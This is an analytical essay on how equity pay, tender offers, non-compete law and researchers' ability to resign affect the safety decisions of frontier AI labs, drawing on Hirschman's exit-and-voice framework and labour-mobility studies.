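# Researcher mobility, equity pay and safety governance at AI labs

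## How AI lab staff are paid and what holds them in place

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for a small pool of researchers who can change employers easily and who receive much of their pay in company shares. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined stake of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. This matters for safety because the people who do the technical work can influence a lab's risky decisions by arguing, refusing or leaving. Such decisions include whether to release a model whose dangers the lab has not fully measured, or whether to stop a training run that has produced something worrying. Do researchers' job options and shareholdings push labs towards caution or towards speed in these decisions?

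Researchers routinely move between the labs. Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within a month, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Money explains some of these moves, and some researchers want shares in a lab before it goes public. They also care about access to computing power, influence over what the lab builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach. Some expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI systems take over more of the research, which would make the ability to leave most valuable now. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had worried about recruits who come for the money rather than the mission.

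### Who can stop a decision, and who carries it out

Safety governance means the boards, trusts, committees and written policies that can delay or stop a lab's decision on safety grounds. The board of directors has the widest legal authority, since it appoints and dismisses the chief executive. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and expect them to protect the value of the shares. OpenAI and Anthropic have departed from that pattern. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit foundation has kept control of OpenAI's business through the restructuring that Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, states that the company's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against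 the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the share structure as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which would give staff a formal as well as a practical part in safety governance.

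Below the board, a lab may have a safety committee that reviews test results before a release and can recommend or order a delay. The lab's written safety policy sets out what to test for and which safeguards should be in place once a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. Anthropic's policy is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

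None of these bodies can act without staff. Trustees choose directors, but they do not observe a model's behaviour directly. A committee learns about a danger only through what the researchers who designed and ran the tests chose to measure and report. If a policy requires safeguards at some threshold, engineers have to build them, and somebody has to judge, often on ambiguous evidence, whether the model has crossed that threshold. Employees also have to carry out any board order to halt a run. If most of the technical staff reject a board's order, the company may no longer be able to operate, even though the board keeps its legal authority.

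So the motives of staff matter even where the formal power sits elsewhere, and pay is one influence on those motives.

### What is in the package

AI lab staff receive part of their pay as a cash salary, which does not rise with the company's valuation. The rest is mostly equity, meaning shares or claims whose value follows the valuation.

A stock option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price before a set date. If that price is $10 and the shares are worth $30, exercising the option brings a gain of $20 per share. If the shares are worth $10 or less, the holder has no reason to exercise the option and can let it lapse. Young companies prefer to grant options because their shares are cheap and the possible gain is large. Goodwin (2023), a law firm that advises on such awards, explains that this preference changes once the shares have risen a great deal, because employees see less room for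 growth in each share and the company may doubt that options are enough to keep them.

Companies at that stage tend to turn to restricted stock units, or RSUs. An RSU is a promise to issue one share once the employee has met certain conditions. The employee doesn't pay for the share, so a unit on a $10 share is worth $10, or $5 if the price halves. RSU holders therefore gain from growth, as option holders do, but they also have something to lose if the share price falls.

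For years, OpenAI gave staff profit participation units (PPUs) instead of ordinary options and RSUs. As Sherwood News described, the units were similar to the stakes of OpenAI's investors, who put money into a subsidiary in return for a share of its profits. Victor and Woo's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* called the units essentially rights to future profits. OpenAI had capped its backers' returns, so at least in principle, growth beyond a certain valuation would have gone to the nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring ended that arrangement. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, employees and investors now hold regular equity that grows in proportion to the company. The old units became common stock, and newer grants are often RSUs, according to *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), which the wealth adviser Aspiriant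 addresses to prospective clients. The change matters for the balance between caution and speed because it removed the one feature of OpenAI's pay that limited what staff could gain from extreme commercial success.

Companies in other industries sometimes add debt-like pay, usually for executives. The company owes the employee a fixed sum at a later date, and the employee loses it if the company fails or if a harm named in the contract occurs. Someone who holds mainly debt-like pay wants the firm to survive but gains little if it grows faster.

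### One grant, from award to sale

A researcher who joins an unlisted lab and receives 4,800 RSUs does not own them immediately; they become hers over time, in a process called vesting. Carta's *Restricted stock units (RSU)* sets out the common schedule, in which nothing vests for the first twelve months, a period called the cliff. If she resigns in month eleven, she leaves with no units. At the end of month twelve, a quarter of the grant, 1,200 units, vests at once, and the other 3,600 vest over the next three years at 300 a quarter. If she leaves after exactly two years, she keeps 2,400 units and forfeits the other half.

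She cannot yet turn the units she keeps into money. If an unlisted company issued her shares as soon as she had served the time, she would owe income tax on them without being able to sell any to pay it. Many unlisted companies therefore use what Goodwin calls double-vest RSUs, which require both the period of service and a stock market listing or sale of the company. The listing or sale must happen before an expiry date, commonly five or seven years after the grant. Most companies let a leaver keep the units for which she has served the time, and she receives the shares if the listing comes before the expiry date. Some require her to still be employed on the day of the listing. Under that clause, she would forfeit all 4,800 units if she left a month too early, even after four years of work. A researcher who objected to a decision shortly before a listing would therefore have a very strong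 reason to stay.

Staff may be able to sell sooner through a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy their shares at a set price. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, bought OpenAI stock this way at the end of 2024. It offered $210 a share for up to $1.6 billion of stock, and sellers had to have received their units more than two years earlier, Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI's October 2025 sale had a limit of $30 million per person, according to The American Bazaar. Anthropic was preparing an offer to its staff in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). The company decides whether to hold a tender offer and who may take part, so until it goes public, its management largely controls when employees can turn shares into cash.

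If the lab lists, the units for which our researcher has served the required time turn into shares, and the tax authorities treat their value as wages. Her unvested units keep vesting as before. She may still be unable to sell, because insiders normally agree to a lock-up, most often of 180 days, to avoid flooding the market. Anthropic staged its lock-up when it listed in November 2026. Its current and former employees and consultants, along with directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, and further batches can be sold from mid-December, many of them on dates tied to the company's earnings reports, according to Michael Kramer's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026). The price can move a long way in the meantime. Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 and ended its third day of trading at $88.30, about a fifth lower.

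As a company's valuation grows, employees who resign give up more money in unvested equity. OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in late 2024 to $852 billion in the spring of 2026, according to figures from Fortune and The American Bazaar. The price of each share will have risen proportionally less, because new shares dilute old ones. Still, someone who joined at the earlier valuation and resigned in the spring of 2026 with half a grant unvested would have given up several times that half's original value.

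### Restraints on leaving

Unvested equity is probably the restraint that lab staff feel most directly. They are free to leave, but they forfeit the unvested shares if they do. A rival lab that badly wants a researcher can match what she forfeits, while a university, a regulator or a small safety charity usually can't. Unvested shares are therefore probably a weaker obstacle for a researcher who moves to a competitor than for one who leaves the industry for reasons of conscience.

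Other restraints are contractual. A non-compete clause bars a former employee from joining or founding a rival for a set time. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) puts the typical length at around six months. British courts enforce such a clause only if the employer can show that it is reasonable, but the department worries that many workers obey clauses no court would uphold. California bans non-competes altogether. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, so labs that recruit from one another are subject to different laws.

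Garden leave causes a similar delay. An employee who has given notice stays on the payroll but may neither work nor join a rival until the period ends. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer regulator, issued a nationwide rule against non-competes that never came into force. Morrison Foerster's *Potential Exceptions Under FTC’s Non-Compete Ban* quotes the FTC's reasoning that an arrangement under which the worker remains employed on the same total pay is not a non-compete, because it does not restrict anyone after the job has ended. In practice, garden leave differs from a non-compete in that the lab keeps paying the researcher, which gives it some reason to keep the period short.

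Confidentiality duties forbid departing employees from sharing secrets but leave them free to take any job. In practice, these duties can still limit a researcher's moves, because much of her value to a rival is knowing what worked and what failed at her last employer, and it is hard to separate general skill from trade secrets. They may also deter her from describing a safety problem to outsiders. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a former employer, and does not restrict where she works next. A clawback is the employer's right to take back pay it has already granted or paid, which can put even vested shares at risk.

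The Department for Business and Trade expects that some firms would respond to a ban on non-competes by tightening confidentiality clauses, withdrawing deferred pay from people who join a competitor, or sharing less information internally. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority argued, in a response summarised by Mondaq, that non-competes are a blunt tool and that confidentiality agreements, garden leave and clawbacks may do less harm to mobility. That argument concerns the labour market and doesn't address what employees know about their employer's work. If an AI lab let fewer employees see test results, staff would be as free to resign as before, but fewer would know about problems that might make them want to.

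### Exit, voice and two hypotheses

The vocabulary for this subject comes from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman. He found two basic responses to a decline in an organisation's quality. Its members or customers can leave (exit), or they can try to put things right by complaining, arguing or proposing a change (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and more willing to speak up.

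For a researcher, the decline might be a weakening of safety standards. Exit then means resigning or credibly threatening to, and voice means objecting from inside, through argument, petitions, votes or reports to authorities. The option to exit can strengthen voice, because a manager has more reason to listen to someone who could soon join a rival. It can also replace voice, since someone who can leave easily may not bother with a long internal fight. An employee who stays for her unvested equity may look loyal, but she has no added reason to object to anything, and has some reason to keep quiet if an objection could cost her the job before the next vesting date.

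There are two opposed hypotheses about how these conditions affect a lab's decisions. The restraint hypothesis holds that a lab will avoid decisions its staff consider reckless because it knows that researchers are scarce, that their departure interrupts projects and unsettles colleagues, and that they can find equally good work elsewhere within weeks. Share ownership might strengthen this effect, since an employee with nearly all their savings in one company would suffer badly if an accident ruined it. The hypothesis assumes that enough researchers rank safety above the computing power and pay that also attract them, that they learn of a decision in time, and that losing them would hurt the lab more than a delay would. If those who leave take their skills to a less careful competitor, the lab will have lost staff and the danger may be no smaller.

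The acceleration hypothesis holds that equity pay gives staff a motive to resist a board or committee that orders a pause. The value of their shares depends on expected growth, which depends on releasing better models before rivals do. A pause quickly and visibly costs every shareholding employee money, while the harm it averts is uncertain and would fall mostly on other people. Staff can resist effectively because they can easily move to another lab. They can threaten to leave over too much caution as easily as over too little, and management has to keep the equity attractive or lose them to a lab whose shares are rising faster. The few who object to too little caution forfeit their unvested shares if they resign.

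Under both hypotheses, researchers have considerable power over a lab, but they use it differently. If the restraint hypothesis is right, staff should threaten to resign mostly after decisions they think hasty, and labs should make concessions in response. The acceleration hypothesis predicts that staff will use resignation threats against people who slow the company down, and that there will be more open dissent from those who have already sold their shares or have few to lose.

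## When the ability to leave constrains an employer

A threat to resign restrains a lab only if the researchers would actually leave and losing them would hurt the lab more than the decision they oppose would benefit it. It helps to consider the researcher's choice and the lab's choice separately.

### The researcher's choice and the lab's

A researcher leaves when:

*outside pay + moral cost of staying > inside pay + unvested equity*

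Outside pay is everything her best alternative offers, including any shares a new employer grants to replace the ones she forfeits. The moral cost of staying is the amount of money she would give up to avoid taking part in a decision she thinks wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that she would earn $2 million over the next year by staying and forfeit $4 million in unvested shares by leaving. If a rival offers her a package worth $6 million, even a mild objection is enough to make her leave. If a regulator offers $200,000, she leaves only if she would give up more than $5.8 million to avoid taking part.

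The lab gives way when:

*chance that staff carry out the threat × number leaving × loss per departure > gain from the disputed decision*

The gain might be the revenue from releasing a model before a competitor does. The loss per departure includes the cost of finding a replacement, the delay to projects and whatever a competitor learns from the person who leaves. This loss can far exceed a salary when few people can do the work. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, cites one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number had since grown.

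In another invented case, a lab expects to gain $2 billion from a release that some of its staff consider reckless. Each departure would cost it $50 million, and its managers see a 50% chance that staff who threaten to resign will do so. If 20 people threaten to resign, the expected loss is 0.5 × 20 × $50 million, or $500 million, and the lab goes ahead. If 150 people do, the expected loss is $3.75 billion and the lab backs down. The expected loss equals the gain at 80 people. The credibility of the threat matters as much as the number of people making it. If managers put the chance at 10%, the loss equals the gain only at 400 people.

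The formula assumes that every departure does the lab equal harm, which can't be quite right. A lab can usually cope with losing the first few people, while the loss of a whole team may end a project that the remaining staff don't know how to finish. Small protests therefore probably put less pressure on a lab than the formula implies, and very large ones more.

### Threats that nobody has to carry out

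*A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) recasts Hirschman's argument as a game between an organisation's leaders and its members. The two sides disagree about a policy, and the members' share of the stakes can range from 0 to 1. If the members leave, they get *q* and the leaders get *r*. Because *q* + *r* is less than 1, a departure wastes something the two sides could have divided.

Before the leaders set the policy, the members can organise, which lowers their payoff by *w*. If they don't, the leaders offer them *q*, the least that will keep them. If they do, the two sides split the surplus evenly, and the members receive (1 + *q* − *r*)/2 before subtracting *w*. Organising is worthwhile only when *w* is less than (1 − *q* − *r*)/2. The table applies these formulas to three invented cases in which *w* is 0.2.

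| Staff's position | *q* | *r* | Share if unorganised | Share if organised | Do they organise? | Final result for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor outside options, hard to replace | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.40 |
| Good outside options, hard to replace | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | No | 0.60 |
| Poor outside options, easier to replace | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.45 | No | 0.30 |

In the model, staff with good outside options don't bother to organise, yet they do better than staff who have to, because the leaders concede more from the start. Nobody leaves in any of the three cases. A count of departures therefore can't show whether a lab has few resignations because its managers give way early or because its staff can't afford to go. Gehlbach advises looking at which policy the leaders chose. People do resign from real organisations, partly because managers misjudge their staff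 and partly because staff differ from one another, and the model leaves out both factors.

Unvested equity lowers *q*. In the model, that gives staff more reason to organise but lets the lab concede less whether or not they do. The model assumes that organising is safe. If managers can dismiss the organisers before their shares vest, *w* rises too, and staff may neither leave nor speak up. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a reassessment of Hirschman fifty years on, predicts that leaders will respond when members can leave easily or cannot leave at all, and that problems arise when leaving is possible but difficult. A researcher with a large unvested grant is probably in that middle position.

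### A threat can serve speed as well as caution

Both formulas apply equally whether employees want more caution or less. If the board orders a pause and 150 people would rather resign than wait, the same $3.75 billion counts against the pause. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used the threat of resignation to bring back a chief executive whom the board had dismissed.

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* considers how employees' ability to leave could affect a lab that has promised to pause if it encounters certain dangers. The forum post, whose writer disclaims any knowledge of the labs' internal governance, argues that a pause would most affect capabilities researchers, who work on making models more powerful. They tend to have the highest status and long track records, which helps them rally colleagues, and they could take valuable knowledge to labs that have not paused. A long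 pause would also reduce the value of their unvested shares, so they would have less to lose by leaving. A lab that expects to lose them therefore has a strong incentive never to begin the pause.

Safety researchers may have less leverage. If a lab's managers put the loss of a safety researcher at $10 million instead of $50 million, the possible loss of 150 of them amounts to only $750 million in the example above, and the release goes ahead. One reader of *AI safety has 12 months left*, a 2026 forum post, suggested that labs might fund safety research only to keep their star capabilities researchers happy. Another reader flatly rejected the idea that safety staff have no leverage. If the first reader is even partly right, safety researchers' influence depends on whether the star capabilities researchers share their worries.

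The Brookings essay is optimistic about this. It argues that technical staff hear more criticism than executives do, have less pride invested in past decisions and have less incentive to maximise the share price. The last reason is now weak, given the size of Anthropic employees' stake in their company.

### Waiting for others to move first

Suppose 150 researchers privately oppose the release, and each knows that 80 must act to stop it. Someone who expects only 20 colleagues to act will keep quiet, because she would lose her equity and change nothing. Someone who expects all the others to act can keep quiet too, since the threat will succeed without her. Her choice matters only if the total is likely to be close to 80. This difficulty doesn't arise in Gehlbach's model, because of the assumption that members organise whenever they would be better off together.

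Staff can reduce the risk of going first by signing a letter that takes effect only after a set number of colleagues have signed, or by finding an employer willing to hire the whole group. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* describes another method. Employees of Google DeepMind in the UK, who voted in 2026 to unionise, were considering "research strikes", in which they would keep making minor updates but avoid work likely to improve the main products significantly. Participants would not have to resign or forfeit shares, and managers would struggle to identify them.

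The subject of the dispute also affects how many people will join. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter in 2026 supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *AI safety has 12 months left* attributes this to a fairly binary moral question and a clear antagonist, and expresses doubt that anyone would organise across companies over how to test a model for deception. Most safety decisions inside a lab are of the second kind, such as how much adversarial testing is enough before a release. Informed people disagree about these questions, so eighty signatures would be hard to collect even if the danger were serious.

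### Replacement by colleagues and by AI

The lab may also be able to manage without the people who leave, partly because it can give their computing power to other teams. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a rough idea of how quickly a lab can do this. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week Astra's computing allotment had fallen by a further 59%, but other models had taken up about 85% of what Astra lost. Departures, unlike security restrictions, remove people as well as work, but the lab would probably still lose less than the team's full output.

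AI systems now do a good deal of the research. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for every workday of human labour. The company says it has an automated "research intern" that can handle well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge the results, and more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

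Anthropic's research is speeding up as well. METR, an outside evaluator, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

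AI agents could strengthen researchers' bargaining power before they weaken it. While agents still need direction, a researcher who directs several of them produces more, so the lab loses more when she leaves. If that raised the loss per departure to $100 million, 40 people could stop the release in the earlier example. Once agents can choose problems and judge results, the lab can give them much of her work. If the loss per departure then fell to $10 million, stopping the release would take 400 people. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

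Lovely expects researchers' leverage to end when AI can fully automate AI research. The last row of the table suggests it may fade sooner, because staff who are easier to replace also gain less from organising. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* argues more generally that even dictators have needed other people to do the work, which spreads power through a society, and that advanced AI could remove that need.

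### Who remains after the critics leave

If two researchers have the same offers and the same unvested shares, the one with stronger moral objections to staying will leave first. Hirschman saw this as a danger to voice, the pressure people exert from inside an organization. For example, a threat to resign over a reckless release might succeed only if 80 people join it. If 90 people at the lab would have joined, but 30 of them have already left over an earlier decision, the remaining 60 are too few. The lab then faces less resistance even though nobody has changed their mind.

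Gehlbach argues that leaders typically have an incentive to suppress voice but may or may not want to suppress exit. He notes that dictators often let people emigrate while cracking down on dissent at home. A lab that makes it easy to resign but risky to object internally would follow the same pattern.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) describes two Anthropic researchers who made different choices. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, saying that the labs were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the team that stress-tests the company's methods for keeping AI under control, stayed and said publicly that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. A resignation may attract more attention, but someone who stays can still see internal results and object before a decision. How much internal criticism a lab loses when someone like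 Coxon leaves also depends on who replaces him. According to the Brookings essay, replacements will often hold ideas similar to those of the people who left. That seems less likely if potential applicants who share the critics' concerns have seen them leave and decided not to apply.

### Where leavers go

A lab has the most to fear from a researcher who joins a rival, because it loses her work and a competitor gains it. Whether the move improves safety depends on the rival. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of future AI, moved to Anthropic in 2024. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) described his new role as almost identical, so his safety research could continue there. But a capabilities researcher who leaves a paused lab for one that is still racing helps the second lab reach the dangers that made the first one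 stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a lab that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer.

Others start new labs, as people who left OpenAI did with Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The Brookings essay credits such companies with showing that other approaches are viable and putting pressure on the labs their founders left. But these companies also add competitors, and every lab that reaches a dangerous level of capability is another that might fail to recognise the danger and stop.

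Staff have the least bargaining power when they threaten to leave for a regulator or a non-profit, although such a move may do the most for public oversight. A researcher who makes it takes her knowledge to people who can use it for oversight. Her old employer loses her work, but no rival gains it, so the threat puts less commercial pressure on the employer. Fewer people will also make the move because the pay is lower.

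### Recruitment and the price of a safety reputation

Job applicants can put pressure on a lab without coordinating, just by accepting or declining offers. If enough of them prefer a lab they trust on safety, that lab can hire them for less, and it stands to lose that advantage if it breaks its commitments.

The best-known evidence that researchers accept lower pay for something they value comes from biology. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared multiple job offers made to the same postdoctoral biologists and found that jobs with more scientific freedom paid less. Comparing salaries across people can hide this, because the best scientists tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom. Suppose a star is offered $150,000 by a firm that forbids publishing and $135,000 by one that allows it, while a weaker candidate is offered $100,000 and $90,000 on the same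 terms. If the star takes the job with publishing and the weaker candidate takes the one without, freedom to publish will appear to come with higher pay. Stern's result held for offers from employers other than universities, but it depended heavily on controlling for differences between individuals.

An average discount can hide wide variation. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would require from firms that differed only in how much publishing they allowed. A significant share cared little about publishing, and some considered it a burden. More capable scientists wanted more money to give it up. A secretive firm could therefore hire scientists who don't mind secrecy for little extra pay, but it risked getting weaker ones.

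The same sorting could happen at AI labs. A careless lab doesn't have to pay everyone a premium if it can find enough good researchers who don't worry about safety. It is unknown whether the lab would lose the best researchers, because Sauermann and Roach measured attachment to publishing, and their survey doesn't link ability to concern about safety.

Two other differences between publishing and safety should make the discount smaller for safety. A publication helps its author's career, while a cautious release mostly benefits strangers. A scientist also soon finds out whether her employer lets her publish, but an applicant can't easily check how a lab will behave when a safety commitment becomes expensive. The lab may also change the commitment after she joins, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it removed a provision for a hard pause from its safety policy.

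There is little evidence from the labs themselves. Lazzaro took Leike's move as a sign that a commitment to safety was becoming a recruiting advantage, but one move shows little about what pay he or anyone else would accept. *AI safety has 12 months left* mentions noticeably lower staff turnover at Anthropic and links it to shared beliefs, but fast-rising shares would also keep people from leaving.

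Even a real discount might be too small to change a major decision. If a lab employed 1,000 technical staff at an average of $2 million a year, again invented figures, a 5% discount would save it $100 million annually. The lab would have to lose those savings for twenty years to cancel out the $2 billion gain in the earlier example. A safety reputation probably affects whom a lab can attract more than what it pays them.

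Researchers who accept lower pay because they trust a lab's safety policy are more willing to leave if the lab abandons it. They turned down better pay elsewhere, so they have no financial reason to stay unless they would lose unvested shares.

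## What non-compete laws do to mobility

A non-compete weakens a researcher's threat to resign. If her contract keeps her out of the industry for twelve months without pay, she loses a year's income by leaving, and the rival that offered her a job may fill the post with somebody else. Her lab also has less reason to fear her departure, because much of what she knows about its methods will be out of date before a competitor can use it.

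### The law in the United States

California has refused to enforce non-competes since 1872, with exceptions mainly for people who sell a business. In 2023 its legislature extended the ban to agreements made elsewhere (TechRepublic, *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules*, 2025) and gave workers the right to sue employers who try to enforce one. A companion law required employers to notify current and recent staff in writing by February 2024 that any non-compete they had signed was void. A researcher in San Francisco can therefore resign from OpenAI and join Anthropic without a waiting period.

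Other states restrict non-competes less. Washington, home of Microsoft and Amazon, bans them only for employees who earn less than about $123,000, according to the Department for Business and Trade, and few AI researchers earn less than that. The state will ban them more generally from 30 June 2027.

The FTC's 2024 rule would have brought most of the country close to California's position. It covered almost every non-compete, including some 30 million already signed. A federal court in Texas held that the agency had no authority to make it, and the FTC announced that its commissioners had voted 3–1 in September 2025 to drop their appeals. *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) stressed how many state laws the rule would have displaced.

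In *Moving Forward* (2026), the transcript of an FTC workshop, the agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, agreed that non-competes can harm competition but said that the FTC would have to challenge them case by case. Its recent targets include the country's largest pet cremation firm. The defeat of the rule changed little for labs in California. It matters more to a researcher at an AI company in a state that still enforces non-competes, since she would have to fight her own case or hope that the FTC acted against her employer.

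### Britain, China and the promised reform

In Britain, a non-compete counts as reasonable only if it goes no further than the employer's legitimate business interests require. Few employees learn whether theirs would pass that test. The loser of a court case generally pays the winner's legal costs, and around half of the people YouGov surveyed for an earlier government consultation thought their employer would be likely to enforce a non-compete, according to the Department for Business and Trade. In the same polling, 71% of the clauses lasted longer than three months.

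The previous government promised in May 2023 to limit non-competes to three months but never legislated. Its successor set out several options in a working paper in November 2025. A complete ban would free AI researchers from non-competes, but a ban below a salary threshold would not, because they are among the best-paid employees in the country. The paper also suggested limits that depend on company size, such as three months at firms with more than 250 employees and six months at smaller ones. A researcher could then join a competitor sooner after leaving Google DeepMind than after leaving a start-up.

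Andy Burnham, the prime minister, announced on 9 October 2026 that the government would legislate on non-compete clauses, but he gave no detail of how the law would work (Crane, 2026, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*). The plan also covers lengthy notice periods, according to Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*. AI start-ups had pressed for both changes. Inherent Labs, founded by former DeepMind staff, had published an open letter from 20 founders against non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave (Сизов, 2026, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*). The Budget that followed gave employers little more detail, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*, so the existing test of reasonableness still governs the contracts of London's AI researchers.

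China allows non-competes of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality, so a researcher leaving a Chinese lab such as DeepSeek could face a longer wait than one leaving DeepMind. The employer must pay monthly compensation while the restriction lasts. France, Germany and Italy also require compensation.

### Google DeepMind's year of paid waiting

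DeepMind's non-competes are the best-documented restraint at a frontier lab. Former employees told Business Insider in 2025 that people working on projects such as the Gemini models often had six-month non-competes, and that senior researchers could have twelve-month ones. According to TechSpot, some of them spent the time on garden leave with full pay. One former employee suggested that other employers would not want to sign someone who couldn't start for a year, because a year is a very long time in AI.

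Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director and by then a vice president of AI at Microsoft, had made the issue public that March. He wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week "in despair" about their notice periods and non-competes, called the contracts an abuse of power and urged people not to sign them. Google replied that its contracts were "in line with market standards" and that it used non-competes selectively, given the sensitivity of the work.

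Google confirmed in its reply that the clauses exist, but nobody outside the company knows how many people have them or how often it enforces them. The details come from a few anonymous former employees. De Freitas also had an interest in the matter, since he worked for a competitor and said the people who wrote to him were asking for jobs.

The reports also differ on whether DeepMind's researchers are still employed while they wait, which matters a good deal for safety. heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* describes DeepMind as paying people after they have left, which would be a non-compete with compensation. TechSpot describes garden leave, under which they would still be employees. Someone with a paid non-compete could go straight to a university, a regulator or a safety charity, because none of them competes with Google. Someone on garden leave would have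 to wait even for those jobs. Full pay makes the wait bearable, but the researcher still loses a year of experience in a field that changes every few months.

Some DeepMind staff considered moving to California to escape their contracts. This would be risky, because Google could still sue them in an English court. Others lost offers from start-ups that could not wait for them. In Gehlbach's model, worse outside options give staff more reason to organise. The vote by DeepMind's UK employees to unionise fits that prediction, but a single vote is weak evidence, and the employees may have had other reasons.

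### How much the law changes movement

The legal scholar Ronald Gilson gave the classic account of California's ban on non-competes in a 1999 article on Silicon Valley and Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Both regions had strong universities and electronics firms, but engineers in California changed employers far more readily. Gilson argued that the law came before the more open business culture that earlier writers had credited. California adopted its ban in the nineteenth century, long before it had a technology industry to promote, while Massachusetts enforced non-competes. His evidence is a comparison of only two places, which differed in many other ways.

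Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested the idea in 2006 with monthly data from a large US household survey covering 1994 to 2001. College-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers at a rate about 40% above the average for the computer workers in their sample. Rates were similar in California's other computer clusters, which suggests a statewide cause and not just a local one. Outside the computer industry, Californians moved no more often than people elsewhere, even though the state's ban on non-competes covers every trade. The researchers' explanation was that rapid movement is most useful where firms compete to improve separate parts of a fast-changing technology. If they are right, the ban is likely to matter a great deal in AI. But they compared states whose laws stayed the same throughout, so they could not rule out that other features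 of California explained the difference.

Michigan provided a better test in 1985, when its legislature repealed a set of old competition statutes and, apparently by accident, removed the state's ban on non-competes along with them. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) used patent records to track moves between employers before and after the change, comparing inventors in Michigan with those in other states that still refused to enforce non-competes. Mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to those states, and by more for inventors with firm-specific skills and those in narrow technical fields.

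Because no one had lobbied for the change, a trend in inventors' careers is unlikely to have caused it. Patent records are a crude way to track people, however, because an inventor who moves and never patents again disappears from the data, and the records give only rough dates for moves. The car industry also dominated Michigan, though the researchers tried to allow for this. The result for narrow specialists is probably the most relevant to AI labs, where someone may have spent years on a single stage of training a model. Marx, Jasjit Singh and Fleming later found that enforcement also drove inventors out of Michigan to states that did not enforce non-competes, and some DeepMind staff have considered a similar move.

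Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015, and Natarajan Balasubramanian and co-authors compared later outcomes for those workers with outcomes for workers the ban did not cover. Mobility rose by 11% and the wages of new hires by 4%, according to written testimony to the New York State Senate (2023). If a lab normally lost 10 of every 100 researchers in a year, an 11% increase would mean roughly one more departure. The Hawaiian law also banned non-solicitation clauses (Lobel and Lemley, 2021), so the ban on non-competes may not explain all of these increases. Hawaii's technology sector is also small and far from other employers.

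These effects on the number of people who move are modest. But a threat to resign depends more on whether particular people could leave if they wanted to, and a change in the law might greatly affect their ability to leave without causing many departures.

Non-competes can deter workers from joining competitors even where the law doesn't enforce them. Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara surveyed about 11,500 American workers in 2014 and found that nearly one in five had a non-compete. The clauses were about as common in states that would not enforce them as in states that would. In a companion paper, they found that workers with non-competes were less likely to move to a competitor, whether or not their state enforced the clauses. Those workers received about as many job offers as others, but they often cited the non-compete as a reason for turning down a competitor, especially if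 they expected to be sued.

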